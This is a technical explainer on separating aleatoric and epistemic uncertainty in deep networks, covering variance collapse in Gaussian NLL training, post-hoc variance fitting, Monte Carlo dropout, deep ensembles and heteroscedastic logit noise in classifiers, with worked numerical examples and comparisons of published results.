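One way to reduce the training problem is to average the Gaussian over a range of possible variances instead of using a single value. This gives a Student's t-distribution, whose heavier tails make large errors more probable. In the robot-arm test, a network with this distribution had a better average log-likelihood than beta-NLL with beta = 0.5 (30.4 against 24.7) but a worse RMSE (0.00117 against 0.00096).

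*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) shows that the unmodified loss has no minimum for a sufficiently flexible network. At a minimum, both slopes must be zero. The slope for the prediction, r/σ², is zero only if r = 0, and the slope for the variance is zero only if σ² = r². Together these conditions make the variance zero, where the loss is undefined. Training can only move toward this point until numerical limits, a floor on the variance or early stopping interrupts it.

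Their remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the learned functions simple. They use one network for the prediction, with weights θ, and another for the inverse of the variance, with weights φ:

L = ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [ γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖² ]

The number ρ sets how much the data count against the penalties, and γ divides the penalty between the two networks. Training many networks across the range of both numbers produced a map with five regions, which the paper likens to the phases of a physical material:

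- With heavy penalties on both networks, both outputs are flat and ignore the data.
- With a heavy penalty on the prediction, the prediction stays flat and the variance output accounts for the whole shape of the data as noise.
- With a light penalty on the prediction, the curve passes through every training point and the variance collapses.
- With a moderate penalty on the prediction and almost none on the variance, the variance output copies each individual residual.
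- In a region between these, both outputs follow the data without overfitting.

Some of the borders are sharp, so a small change in the penalties can turn a flat prediction into a memorised one. The map had a similar shape across simulated data, several real datasets and networks of different sizes. It also matched a calculation that replaces the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, which suggests that the regions come from the loss rather than from a particular architecture.

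A full grid search with 22 values for each number takes 484 training runs. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that the diagonal where ρ = 1 − γ crosses the good region, so one run for each value along that line is enough. They compared this method with beta-NLL (β = 0.5) on data scaled to a variance of 1. On a concrete-strength dataset, the mean squared error was 0.11 for their method and 15 for beta-NLL. For a measure of sunlight in a climate simulation, with 10 million training examples, it was 0.29 for their method and 0.49 for beta-NLL. On power-plant data, beta-NLL was slightly better, with 0.03 against 0.04.

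Several of these gaps probably overstate the difference between the methods. A squared error of 15 on data with a variance of 1 means that beta-NLL failed in at least some runs. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained it for 500,000 passes through a few hundred examples, whereas Seitzer and colleagues had stopped training early on datasets of this kind. The regularised method also failed on the Boston house prices, where its squared error was 1.22, while predicting the average price for every house would score about 1.

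Even the diagonal search requires training many models, which is impractical for a large vision network. A setting that works well for one network may also not work for another. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025), which develops the same theory further, found that independently trained networks often cross the borders at different points.

### Fitting the variance after the network

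One way to address collapse with less computation is to estimate the variance from examples the network has not memorised. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, train an ordinary network with squared error, freeze it, and then fit a variance output on held-out data. Nix and Weigend had used held-out data to fit the variance of a small network in 1994, as one phase of a longer procedure. Stirn and colleagues had considered training two separate networks in a similar sequence, but rejected this as wasteful because the networks would share no features.

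The 2026 method avoids this waste by reading the features of the frozen network. For each layer l, with features z_l, it fits a single linear variance head:

σ_l²(x) = softplus(w_l · z_l(x))

It then weights the Gaussians from all layers equally. They share the same prediction and differ only in their variances, so the final prediction is exactly as accurate as the frozen network's.

The earlier layers are included because a network trained only to predict the average answer may discard information about the noise before the last layer. This can happen when one input feature determines the average and a different one determines the noise. In most of the tests, heads on intermediate layers did better than heads on the last layer. Lost information only partly explains this. For ten of the thirteen quantities tested, a small nonlinear network on the last layer closed the gap, though only with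 a well-chosen weight penalty, so the information was still present but a linear head could not extract it.

The tests covered ten properties of small molecules, two tabular datasets, and UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with age. The UTKFace results show how severe the collapse can be. The first NLL column gives the trained model's average loss on test images. The second gives that loss after Jordahn and colleagues multiplied all the predicted variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data. Lower values are better.

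| Training method | Average error (years) | NLL before rescaling | NLL after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 4.86 | 27.4 | 3.37 |
| Natural parametrisation | 4.90 | 54.9 | 3.41 |
| Beta-NLL | 4.87 | 12.1 | 3.32 |
| Faithful loss | 4.88 | 104 | 3.60 |
| Squared error, constant variance | 4.88 | none | 3.43 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | 4.88 | none | 3.25 |

All three repairs for the first failure collapse, and the faithful loss collapses worst. Rescaling the variances by a single constant corrects most of the problem, because the networks usually ranked their predictions correctly from most to least certain and got only the scale wrong. Even after rescaling, the faithful loss does worse than a constant variance, which fits the concern that features learned only for the prediction may not suit a variance head attached to the last layer.

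Fitting the variance afterwards gave the best likelihood on most of the thirteen quantities. Beta-NLL did better on California house prices, with an NLL of 0.434 against 0.519, and on one molecular property for which the squared-error network had trained poorly. For one of the molecular energies, fitting on 200 held-out examples was enough to beat the jointly trained networks. Fitting took about one hour on a CPU, while training a network took about 16 hours on a GPU. Researchers can therefore add a variance output to models that are too large to retrain, as Jordahn and colleagues did for two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules.

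The method needs held-out data, and it gives up any accuracy that attenuation might have brought, because noisy labels keep their full weight while the network trains. It was also tested only on tasks with a single answer per input. For the photographs, it averaged the features over the whole image, which would not work for a depth network that needs a different variance at each pixel.

Jordahn and colleagues also question how common the first failure is. In their experiments, the jointly trained networks predicted about as accurately as networks trained with squared error, provided that training continued until the predictions stopped improving. They suspect that other researchers stopped when the validation likelihood was best, which can happen before the predictions are good. This may explain part of the evidence, because Seitzer and colleagues selected their models by validation likelihood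 in the sliding-object and robot-arm tests. In the depth test they selected by depth error, and the NLL was only 2 percent worse than squared error. Early stopping cannot explain the sine wave result, where the fit was still bad after 10 million updates.

A variance fitted afterwards includes the network's mistakes as well as the noise. Jordahn and colleagues state that this kind of output treats all the remaining error as aleatoric.

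One of their side experiments also bears on Kendall and Gal's claim that the aleatoric estimate does not rise on out-of-distribution inputs. They used the predicted variance to distinguish the test molecules from molecules in another dataset, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For one molecular energy, the variance from ordinary NLL training scored 0.914, so it was usually higher on the unfamiliar molecules, while the variance fitted afterwards scored 0.709. For another property, the NLL variance scored lower than the later fit, at 0.680 against 0.867. These networks compute the variance as a sum over atoms, so differences in molecule size may contribute to the scores. Even so, how the variance responded to unfamiliar inputs depended on the training method and the property being predicted.

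## Sampling the weights and adding the two variances

A variance head's output is computed with one set of weights, so it does not measure how much the prediction would change under other plausible weights. Measuring that requires many plausible sets of weights, and training a separate network for each would take a lot of computation. Kendall and Gal use dropout to get them from a single network.

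### Monte Carlo dropout as a procedure

Dropout switches off each unit in a layer with probability p, drawing a new random mask at every training step. Most software also divides the outputs of the surviving units by 1 − p to keep the average signal the same. Monte Carlo dropout keeps drawing masks after training. The same image passes through the network T times, each time with a new mask, and each pass gives a depth and a noise variance for every pixel. The average of the T depths is the prediction. The variance of the depths estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the noise variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

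Kendall and Gal used DenseNet, a design in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, with dropout at p = 0.2 after every convolutional layer. They ran 50 passes, as *Bayesian SegNet* had done. A variance computed from only a few passes is unreliable. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from T passes is about √(2/(T − 1)), or 20 percent for 50 passes, 32 percent for 20 and 71 percent for 5.

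### The same procedure as approximate inference

Dropout passes count as samples from a posterior because of a technique called variational inference. It replaces the true posterior over the weights with a simpler distribution q(W) and adjusts q until the two are as close as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise:

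KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log q(W) − log p(W)] − E_q[log p(Y | X, W)] + log p(Y | X)

E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The last term contains the probability that nobody can compute for a large network, but it does not depend on q, so we can ignore it when searching for the best q. The first term keeps q near the prior, and the second favors weights that explain the training data.

With dropout, q is the distribution that the random masks produce. In each draw, all the weights leaving a unit either keep their trained values or become zero. For this q, Kendall and Gal give the quantity to minimize as

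L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, Wᵢ) + ((1 − p)/(2N)) ‖θ‖²

where N is the number of training examples, Wᵢ is the network with a random mask for example i, and θ stands for the trained weights. This is the ordinary loss of a network trained with dropout and weight decay. Anyone who has trained a network this way therefore already has an approximate posterior, and each pass with a new mask draws a sample from it.

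Every sample from q is a thinned copy of the same trained network, so q cannot represent two very different networks that fit the data equally well. Training adjusts θ but not p, which the practitioner must choose in advance.

### The cost of fifty passes

Kendall and Gal report that taking 50 samples often makes the network 50 times slower. At 150 milliseconds per pass, one image takes 7.5 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 100 metres in that time. Running the passes in parallel was difficult because the graphics card had too little memory. Faster hardware shortens each pass, but 50 passes run one after another still take 50 times as long as one.

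The ratio depends on where the dropout layers are. Some networks, such as ResNet, have dropout only near the end, so a program can compute the early layers once and repeat only the last few for each sample. DenseNet has dropout throughout, so every sample needs a complete pass.

Other methods avoid repeated passes. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, start from one trained network and estimate how much its prediction would change if the training set had been different. They treat the network as a linear model near its trained weights, which lets them use standard formulas from linear regression. But these formulas require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is only possible approximately for large networks.

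### The objection to a fixed dropout rate

Critics of Monte Carlo dropout object that the spread depends on the dropout rate somebody picked and need not shrink as data accumulate. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the last layer has 100 units, each contributing 0.03 metres to a predicted depth of 3 metres. If dropout acts on these units, the variance of the prediction is

(3² / 100) · p/(1 − p)

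At p = 0.2 the variance is 0.0225 square metres, a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. At p = 0.5 it is 0.09 square metres, or 30 centimetres. If the same output is split evenly among 400 units instead of 100, the standard deviation at p = 0.2 falls to 7.5 centimetres. The formula does not include the number of training images.

Training discourages spread to some extent, because the average squared error over random masks equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance between masks. But this effect is equally strong per example whatever the size of the dataset. In the loss above, N affects only the weight penalty, which fades as the dataset grows. With p fixed and unlimited data, the spread would settle at a level that depends on p and the architecture and is generally not zero, whereas true epistemic uncertainty about the weights would vanish.

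Dropout rates vary widely. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used 0.25. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, used 0.1 in most of their networks. In a network for sequences, dropout in every layer had worked badly, so they used it in a single layer at a rate of 0.02. Others have used 0.5. The factor p/(1 − p) is about 49 times as large at 0.5 as at 0.02.

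One remedy is to tune the dropout rate p. Gustafsson and colleagues, whose comparison of dropout with ensembles appears below, varied p on their small test problems and kept the best value. *Concrete Dropout* makes p trainable by replacing the on-off switch with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can lower the rate as data accumulate. Kendall and Gal also found that the spread did fall when they trained on more images. The calculation above allows this, because more data can also change the contributions of the units. In some of their tests, Yi and Bessa multiply the total variance by a constant, chosen on validation data so that 95 percent intervals contain 95 percent of the answers.

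These replies answer part of the objection. Tuning on predictive quality or rescaling the total uncertainty can make it about the right size. But neither determines how much of it should be epistemic, so a well-tuned dropout network can still divide it wrongly between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed a simpler source of samples in 2017. They trained several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averaged the predicted distributions. In a deep ensemble with variance heads, each member predicts one depth and one variance per pixel, and these predictions replace those from the dropout passes. There is no dropout rate to choose, but the compute needed for training and prediction grows with the number of members.

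Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön compared ensembles with MC dropout in their 2020 paper *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*. They argue that an ensemble is also a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to reach different solutions, so even a small ensemble can cover several regions of the posterior, whereas dropout masks produce variations of a single solution.

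They first tested this on a sine curve whose noise changes with the input. The networks were small enough to compare with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the reference for Bayesian networks. The training inputs ranged from −3 to 3, and the comparison covered −7 to 7. Ensembles came closer to the reference than dropout did, even at the best dropout rate they tried.

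Their vision tests simulated a change of environment by training only on computer-generated images and testing on real ones. In depth completion, the network receives a photograph and a few laser depth measurements and fills in the remaining depths. Gustafsson and colleagues trained on 18,930 synthetic examples and tested on 1,000 real ones. They used up to 32 ensemble members or dropout passes and measured two things:

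- how well the uncertainty ranks the pixels from smallest to largest error
- how closely the share of correct answers inside each prediction interval matches the stated share

Ensembles ranked the pixels better throughout. Their calibration, meaning how well the intervals matched the answers, improved as they gained members, while dropout's calibration got worse with more passes.

For segmentation, Gustafsson and colleagues trained on 2,975 synthetic street scenes and tested on 500 real ones. A network trained on real images scored 76 percent on the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, while the networks trained on synthetic images scored in the low forties. Ensembles and dropout both improved with more samples, ensembles faster. The ensembles' calibration error dropped sharply and then levelled off as they went from overconfident to slightly too cautious, while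 dropout stayed somewhat overconfident. The researchers repeated the training many times, using 33 ensemble members and 16 dropout networks for depth alone, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking. They concede that careful tuning might close the gap on individual tasks.

Newer comparisons are less one-sided. Yi and Bessa found that ensembles trained with the Gaussian NLL had a lower average error than dropout networks on six of eight small tabular datasets, but a better average log-likelihood on only four. Several of the gaps were smaller than the variation between data splits. On eight sets of photographs and synthetic images, the dropout networks failed to converge, and they describe ensembles as the strongest of the jointly trained methods.

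Yet disagreement between members does not directly measure the effect of limited data, because all members normally see the same training set and differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) separated the two effects for classifiers. They made up to 25 versions of each training set by randomly reweighting the examples, and trained a separate ensemble on each version. They measured the effect of the data sample from differences between these ensembles, and the effect of the seeds from differences within each one.

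| Dataset | Effect of the data sample, relative to the effect of the seeds |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 0.11 |
| ImageNet (1.28 million photographs) | 0.30 |
| AG News (120,000 articles) | 0.37 |
| ISIC (900 images of skin lesions) | 0.66 |

Jain and Bates conclude that ordinary ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, because the seeds account for the larger part of it on all four datasets. But the part they miss is largest for the skin images, which are by far the smallest dataset and the kind for which Kendall and Gal most recommend an epistemic estimate. Comparisons across datasets are only approximate because the networks and training methods differed.

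Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. If so, much of the ensemble's spread is a poor guide to where new data would help, and finding those places is one of the main reasons to estimate epistemic uncertainty separately.

### The sum of the two variances

The formula for combining the two terms follows from a general rule called the law of total variance. For given weights W, the network predicts a Gaussian with mean ŷ_W and variance σ²_W. The average of y² under that Gaussian is σ²_W + ŷ²_W. Averaging over the weights and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

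Var(y) = E[σ²_W] + E[ŷ²_W] − (E[ŷ_W])²

The last two terms together are the variance of ŷ_W, so

Var(y) = E[σ²_W] + Var[ŷ_W]

The average noise variance is the aleatoric term, and the variance of the predictions is the epistemic term. Kendall and Gal replace the averages over W with averages over T dropout passes:

Var(y) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ σ̂ₜ² + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²

Nothing in this derivation is specific to dropout, and Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori apply it to ensembles and other sampling methods. Suppose four passes give the following values for one pixel:

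| Pass | Predicted depth (metres) | Predicted variance (square metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.07 |
| Average | 3.1 | 0.05 |

The depths differ from their average by −0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0.3. The squares of these differences add up to 0.14, and dividing by four gives an epistemic variance of 0.035. The aleatoric variance is the average in the last column, 0.05. The total variance is 0.085, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29 metres. Epistemic variance makes up 41 percent of the total.

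The two uncertainties are added as variances, not as standard deviations. With standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.22 metres, adding the variances and taking the square root gives 0.29 metres, while adding the standard deviations directly would give 0.41. If the network outputs log variances, they have to be converted to variances before averaging. For example, if two passes give variances of 0.01 and 1, the average is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms first and then converting gives 0.1.

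The formula also divides by T rather than T − 1, which makes the epistemic term too small on average. Dividing by T − 1 raises the term by only 2 percent with 50 passes, but with four passes it raises the term in the example from 0.035 to 0.047.

The four passes predict different noise variances, from 0.04 to 0.07, as well as different depths, but the formula keeps only the average noise variance. The epistemic term therefore leaves out uncertainty about the noise level. The total variance also describes a single bell curve, even if the predictions from the passes form separate groups.

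### Why neither term is pure

The law of total variance guarantees that the two terms add up exactly to the variance of the model's own predicted distribution, but not that σ²_W is the true noise. Even with fixed weights, the variance head's output includes the square of the prediction's own error as well as the noise, as a theorem by Yi and Bessa confirms. Dropout adds another term. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, extends their theorem to random masks.

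Take an input x whose label is y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true depth and the noise ε has mean zero and variance s². Across random masks, the predictions have a mean ȳ and a variance d². Write b = f(x) − ȳ for the error of the averaged prediction. The derivation assumes that:

- the network has not memorised the label, so ε is independent of the weights and the mask
- the variance head has reached its best value for inputs like x
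- the dropout rate is the same in training and at test time

The best variance output is the average squared residual. Kendall and Gal compute the residual from one random pass through the network, so it contains the noise, the error of the average prediction and the deviation of that pass from the average. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

average of (y − ŷ_W)² = s² + b² + d²

Because the variance head shares layers with the depth output, it may be able to adjust its output to the effect of the current mask. Its best value for each mask is then s² + (f(x) − ŷ_W)². The average over masks is still s² + b² + d², so the aleatoric term is the same whether or not the head adjusts to the mask.

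The combined formula then adds the epistemic term, d², to an aleatoric term that already includes it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the averaged prediction is off by 0.1 metres, and the dropout variance is 0.0225, as in the earlier example with 100 units.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True noise variance | s² | 0.04 |
| Aleatoric term | s² + b² + d² | 0.0725 |
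| Epistemic term | d² | 0.0225 |
| Total | s² + b² + 2d² | 0.095 |
| Expected squared error of the averaged prediction | s² + b² | 0.05 |

The aleatoric term is almost twice the true noise variance, and the total is almost twice the error it should predict. A deep ensemble gives the same result under the same assumptions. Each member learns s² plus its own squared error, and the average of the members' squared errors is b² plus the variance between members.

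Double counting may help explain why dropout's calibration in depth completion got worse with more passes. The epistemic term is zero with a single pass and grows toward d² as passes are added. If the intervals were already wide enough with one pass, more passes would make them too wide. Double counting would not explain the result if the intervals were too narrow with one pass.

For inputs like the training data, leaving out the epistemic term would remove the double counting. But on unfamiliar inputs the variance output is unreliable, and the epistemic term may be the only part of the total that responds to the unfamiliarity.

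Memorisation has the opposite effect, because it makes the residuals, and so the learned noise, too small. For example, in linear regression with k coefficients and N examples, the average squared residual on the training data is (1 − k/N) times the noise variance, so fitting 20 coefficients to 100 examples gives an estimate that is 20 percent too low.

In a large network this can lead to variance collapse, but dropout limits how far the predicted variance falls. Even if the averaged prediction matches every training label, individual passes still scatter around it, so the variance head learns d² instead of zero. The aleatoric term then consists entirely of dropout spread. Ensemble members trained without dropout have no such lower limit on their predicted variance.

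The predicted noise also affects the epistemic term. Loss attenuation weakens the penalty for disagreement between dropout masks where the predicted noise is high, so the spread at those pixels can be larger simply because training did less to reduce it.

Some of the correlation between the two maps would remain even with perfect estimates because, as Nodet and George point out, noise in the training labels makes a model less certain. The average of 100 measurements has a variance of 0.01 if each has a noise variance of 1, and 0.04 if each has a noise variance of 4. A noisy region therefore has more epistemic uncertainty than a quiet one with the same amount of data. A correlation between the maps is not enough to show that a method has failed to separate the two uncertainties, so a fair test needs data with known noise.

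### Tests with known noise

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori used a curve, x sin x, with one source of constant noise and another that grows in proportion to x. They trained on 1,000 points between 0 and 10 and tested on 200 points between 10 and 15. If 0.3 is the standard deviation of each noise source, the total noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 at x = 0, about 3.0 at x = 10 and 4.5 at x = 15. They compared five networks:

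- an ordinary one with a variance head
- one with dropout
- one with DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units
- an ensemble of five
- one with Flipout, which draws the weights from learned Gaussian distributions

With the Gaussian NLL, dropout and DropConnect overestimated epistemic uncertainty inside the training range, while the ensemble and Flipout underestimated it outside that range. With beta-NLL at β = 0.5, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty grew beyond x = 10, as it should, but Flipout's fell. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori conclude that how well a model separates the two uncertainties depends on both the sampling method and the loss.

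Beyond the training range, the aleatoric term stayed constant for the ensemble and Flipout but kept rising with the true noise for the ordinary network. Kendall and Gal claim that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise on out-of-distribution data. A constant estimate would fit that claim and still be wrong, because an estimate that stayed at its x = 10 level would miss more than half of the true variance at x = 15. However, the ordinary network may have succeeded by luck, since nothing in the training data shows that the noise keeps growing.

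The paper's conclusions are also inconsistent. The abstract ranks ensembles best overall, while the discussion of this experiment praises DropConnect with beta-NLL for disentanglement. Both judgments come from plots of a one-dimensional problem, so they are weak evidence about which method would work best on images.

Yi and Bessa tested a method designed to keep the terms apart, and they used the same curve. Their method has three steps:

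1. Train a network to predict the average answer, using squared error.
2. Freeze it and train a separate, much smaller network on its squared residuals to predict the noise variance.
3. Fix that variance and train a Bayesian network, which gives a new average prediction and the epistemic spread.

They then repeat the last two steps, usually once. In the second step, they use a Gamma likelihood, because the square of Gaussian noise follows a Gamma distribution whose mean is the noise variance. This avoids the unstable gradients of the Gaussian NLL. In the third step, they prefer to sample with a form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the training updates and saves the weights at intervals as samples from the posterior.

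In the notation above, this should remove d² from the aleatoric term when the variance network learns from the residuals of an averaged prediction rather than those of a single random pass. It does not remove b², and Yi and Bessa note that their theorem about squared error also applies to their own method.

On the curve, Yi and Bessa found that jointly trained networks overestimated the noise from about x = 8 onward, and more strongly beyond x = 10, with every sampling method they used. On nearly the same problem, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had found that an ensemble's noise estimate was flat beyond x = 10. A variance head's output outside its training range therefore seems to depend on details of the network and its training. The three-step method followed the noise more closely, but it still tended to be overconfident outside the training range when the sampler was dropout, an ensemble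 or another variational method.

Their larger test used simulations of a composite material under load. The same deformation produces different stresses depending on how the material's particles are arranged, so they ran 100 simulations per test input to measure this variation directly. With the Langevin sampler, the three-step method did better than its jointly trained counterpart on all of their measures, and the jointly trained networks overestimated both uncertainties unless they were trained on more than about 600 sequences.

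Yi and Bessa score the noise estimate with the Wasserstein distance, which combines the errors in the predicted mean and standard deviation. A more accurate mean improves the score even if the noise estimate is unchanged, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from a purer aleatoric term.

The ensemble version of the three-step method improved the mean and the noise estimate, but its epistemic term became too small. Yi and Bessa explain that training is easier once the noise estimate is fixed, so the ensemble members reach nearly the same solution and make similar predictions. This fits Jain and Bates's finding that ensemble spread mostly reflects randomness in training.

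Evidence from photographs is thinner. APPA-REAL is a collection of face images in which about 38 people guessed the age of each person, so the variation among the guesses is a measure of the true noise. The table compares three methods, with lower values better in the first two columns:

| Method | Error in the age (RMSE) | Wasserstein distance | Coverage of 95 percent intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
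| Beta-NLL, one network | 18.29 | 18.56 | none |
| Joint training with Langevin sampling | 18.57 | 20.39 | 50 percent |
| Three-step method with Langevin sampling | 17.72 | 13.50 | 55 percent |

The three-step method is best in every column, but intervals that should contain 95 percent of the answers contain only 55 percent.

Yi and Bessa also trained networks to predict a number from images of cells. The training images had answers between 50 and 150, and the test images had answers from 0 to 200. The intervals of a jointly trained ensemble, rescaled to cover 95 percent of validation answers, covered 56 percent of the test answers, and the three-step ensemble covered 59 percent. Epistemic uncertainty should have widened the intervals for the unfamiliar images, but it did not widen them nearly enough with either kind of training.

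Yi and Bessa give two accounts of how uncertainty divides under such shifts. In the main text, they write that both terms rise together and call the aleatoric rise undesirable. In the appendix, they write that their method's aleatoric term stays stable on the unfamiliar cell images, while both terms rise in jointly trained networks. The true noise in these images is unknown, so the experiment cannot show which aleatoric estimate is more accurate.

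## Classification: noise placed on the logits

A depth network learns its noise variance from residuals. A classifier has no residuals because each pixel's label is a class name, such as road or car, and there is no distance between classes for a loss to square and divide by a variance. Classifiers train instead on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the labelled class.

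Cross-entropy already accounts for noisy labels in one sense. If annotators mark a certain kind of border pixel as road 70 percent of the time and as car 30 percent, the loss is lowest when the softmax outputs 0.7 and 0.3. Kendall and Gal acknowledge that every classification task technically has input-dependent uncertainty. They wanted loss attenuation for classifiers as well, and they put the noise on the logits because logits, like depths, are continuous.

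### The loss and its missing minus sign

For every pixel, the network outputs a mean logit f and a standard deviation σ for each class, which makes 22 numbers for 11 classes. Computing the loss takes five steps:

1. Draw a random number ε for each class from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Multiply each ε by its σ and add f, which gives a noisy logit.
3. Turn the noisy logits into probabilities with the softmax.
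4. Repeat these steps T times and average the probability of the labelled class.
5. Take the negative logarithm of the average.

For one pixel with labelled class c, this is

x̂ₜ = f + σ · εₜ

L = −log [ (1/T) Σₜ exp( x̂ₜ,c − log Σⱼ exp x̂ₜ,ⱼ ) ]

where j runs over all classes. The expression inside the outer exponential is the logarithm of a softmax probability, in a form that avoids numerical overflow. The draws are necessary because nobody knows an exact formula for the average softmax of Gaussian logits. Kendall and Gal's printed loss omits the minus sign, and minimizing it as printed would push the probability of the correct class toward zero.

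Only the last layer needs sampling. All the draws reuse the same means and standard deviations, so they need a single pass through the network, unlike Monte Carlo dropout. The draws still add computation in dense prediction. For a 360 by 480 image with 11 classes, 100 draws, the minimum that Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori recommend, require about 190 million random numbers.

### What the noise does to right and wrong labels

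Suppose there are two classes and the logit of one is 2 higher than the other. Without noise, the softmax gives the favoured class a probability of 0.88. Adding independent noise with a variance of 2 to each logit gives the gap between them a standard deviation of 2. Because the softmax curve flattens near 1, noise that shrinks the gap lowers the probability more than noise that widens it by the same amount raises it. The average probability therefore falls to about 0.78.

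| | No noise | Noise on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favoured class | 0.881 | 0.775 |
| Loss if the label is the favoured class | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Loss if the label is the other class | 2.13 | 1.49 |
| Size of the gradient for the gap, favoured class | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| Size of the gradient for the gap, other class | 0.881 | 0.500 |

Noise reduces the loss from a wrong label and slightly increases the loss from a right one. It lowers the average loss once more than about 17 percent of similar pixels carry the other label. It also shrinks the gradient from a wrong label by almost half, which is the attenuation Kendall and Gal wanted.

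A confident mistake raises the predicted variance, as a large residual does in regression. Using an approximation to the loss, Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) derived in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* that training raises the variance of a wrong class when that class has more than half of the probability, and lowers it otherwise. As with depth, bad labels and objects the model has not yet learned affect the loss in the same way.

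The average over draws has to be inside the logarithm. With a single draw per training step, the average loss in the example would be 2.36 for the wrong label and 0.36 for the right one, both higher than without noise. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so noise raises the average single-draw loss for any example. Training with one draw therefore doesn't reward predicting noise, and using too few draws pushes the learned variance below the value an exact average would give.

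### Variances that the labels do not determine

A logit gap of 1.24 with no noise also gives a probability of 0.775, so we can't tell from the labels of one kind of pixel which explanation is right. In general, the labels determine only how often each of the K classes occurs, which amounts to K − 1 independent numbers, while the network outputs 2K. The learned variance then depends on how the network shares weights between inputs and on the path that training takes. There is therefore less reason to interpret a variance head as a measure of noise in classification than in regression, where we can observe the variance directly in the scatter of repeated measurements of the same distance around their mean.

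Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With two classes, only the noise in the difference between the two logits matters, so variances of 4 for road and 0 for car have the same effect as 2 for each. A map of the road variance alone would show 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

An ordinary softmax classifier already has implicit noise on its logits. In *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*, Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020) adopted a model from economics in which each option's utility is the sum of a fixed part and a random part, and the option with the highest utility wins. If the random parts are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a variance of about 1.64, each option's probability of winning is exactly the softmax of the fixed parts,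 which are the logits in a classifier. The variance head adds Gaussian noise on top of this, so a predicted variance of zero doesn't mean that the label is certain.

### Correlated noise between classes

Kendall and Gal draw the noise for each class independently. Confusions between classes are rarely independent, since a photograph that might show either of two similar dog breeds is very unlikely to show an elephant. The 2021 method of Collier and colleagues, known as HET, for heteroscedastic, predicts a covariance matrix over all classes for each image. With 1,000 classes, the full matrix has a million entries, so HET builds it from far fewer numbers:

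Σ(x) = V(x) V(x)ᵀ + diag(d(x)²)

V has one row per class and only R columns, and d holds one number per class. With 1,000 classes and R = 15, the network outputs 16,000 numbers per image to describe the noise.

HET also divides the noisy logits by a temperature τ before the softmax, which shrinks or enlarges the built-in Gumbel noise relative to the learned noise. At a low temperature, the learned noise determines the label almost alone, but the gradients are more erratic. Kendall and Gal's loss corresponds to τ = 1. In principle, a network could reproduce the effect of any temperature by rescaling its means and standard deviations, so the temperature mostly affects training.

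It has a large effect on the results. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a set of over 1.2 million labelled photographs, and average precision on two datasets with many more classes. ImageNet-21k has 21,843 classes, and JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images, has over 17,000.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned noise | 76.7 | 45.9 | 63.1 |
| Independent noise, τ = 1 | not reported | 45.9 | 63.1 |
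| Independent noise, tuned τ | 78.7 | 46.8 | 64.1 |
| Correlated noise, tuned τ | 79.3 | 47.0 | 64.7 |

The 2017 setting did not improve results on the two largest datasets. Once the temperature was tuned, independent noise gave most of the gain on all three datasets, and correlations added at most 0.6 points. The best temperature was 0.9 for ImageNet and 0.15 for the other two. In 2020, Collier and colleagues ran experiments with deliberately corrupted labels, and the best temperature was 3 on one dataset of small photographs and 10 on a set of house numbers. A variance of 1 therefore represents different amounts of label noise on different datasets.

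Extra parameters explain little of HET's 2.6-point gain on ImageNet, since adding as many to the ordinary classifier raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points. Training the ordinary classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and no variance head, gave more than half of the gain, raising accuracy to 78.2%. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but carry only one label, and Collier and colleagues argue that both HET and the separate outputs help with this mismatch.

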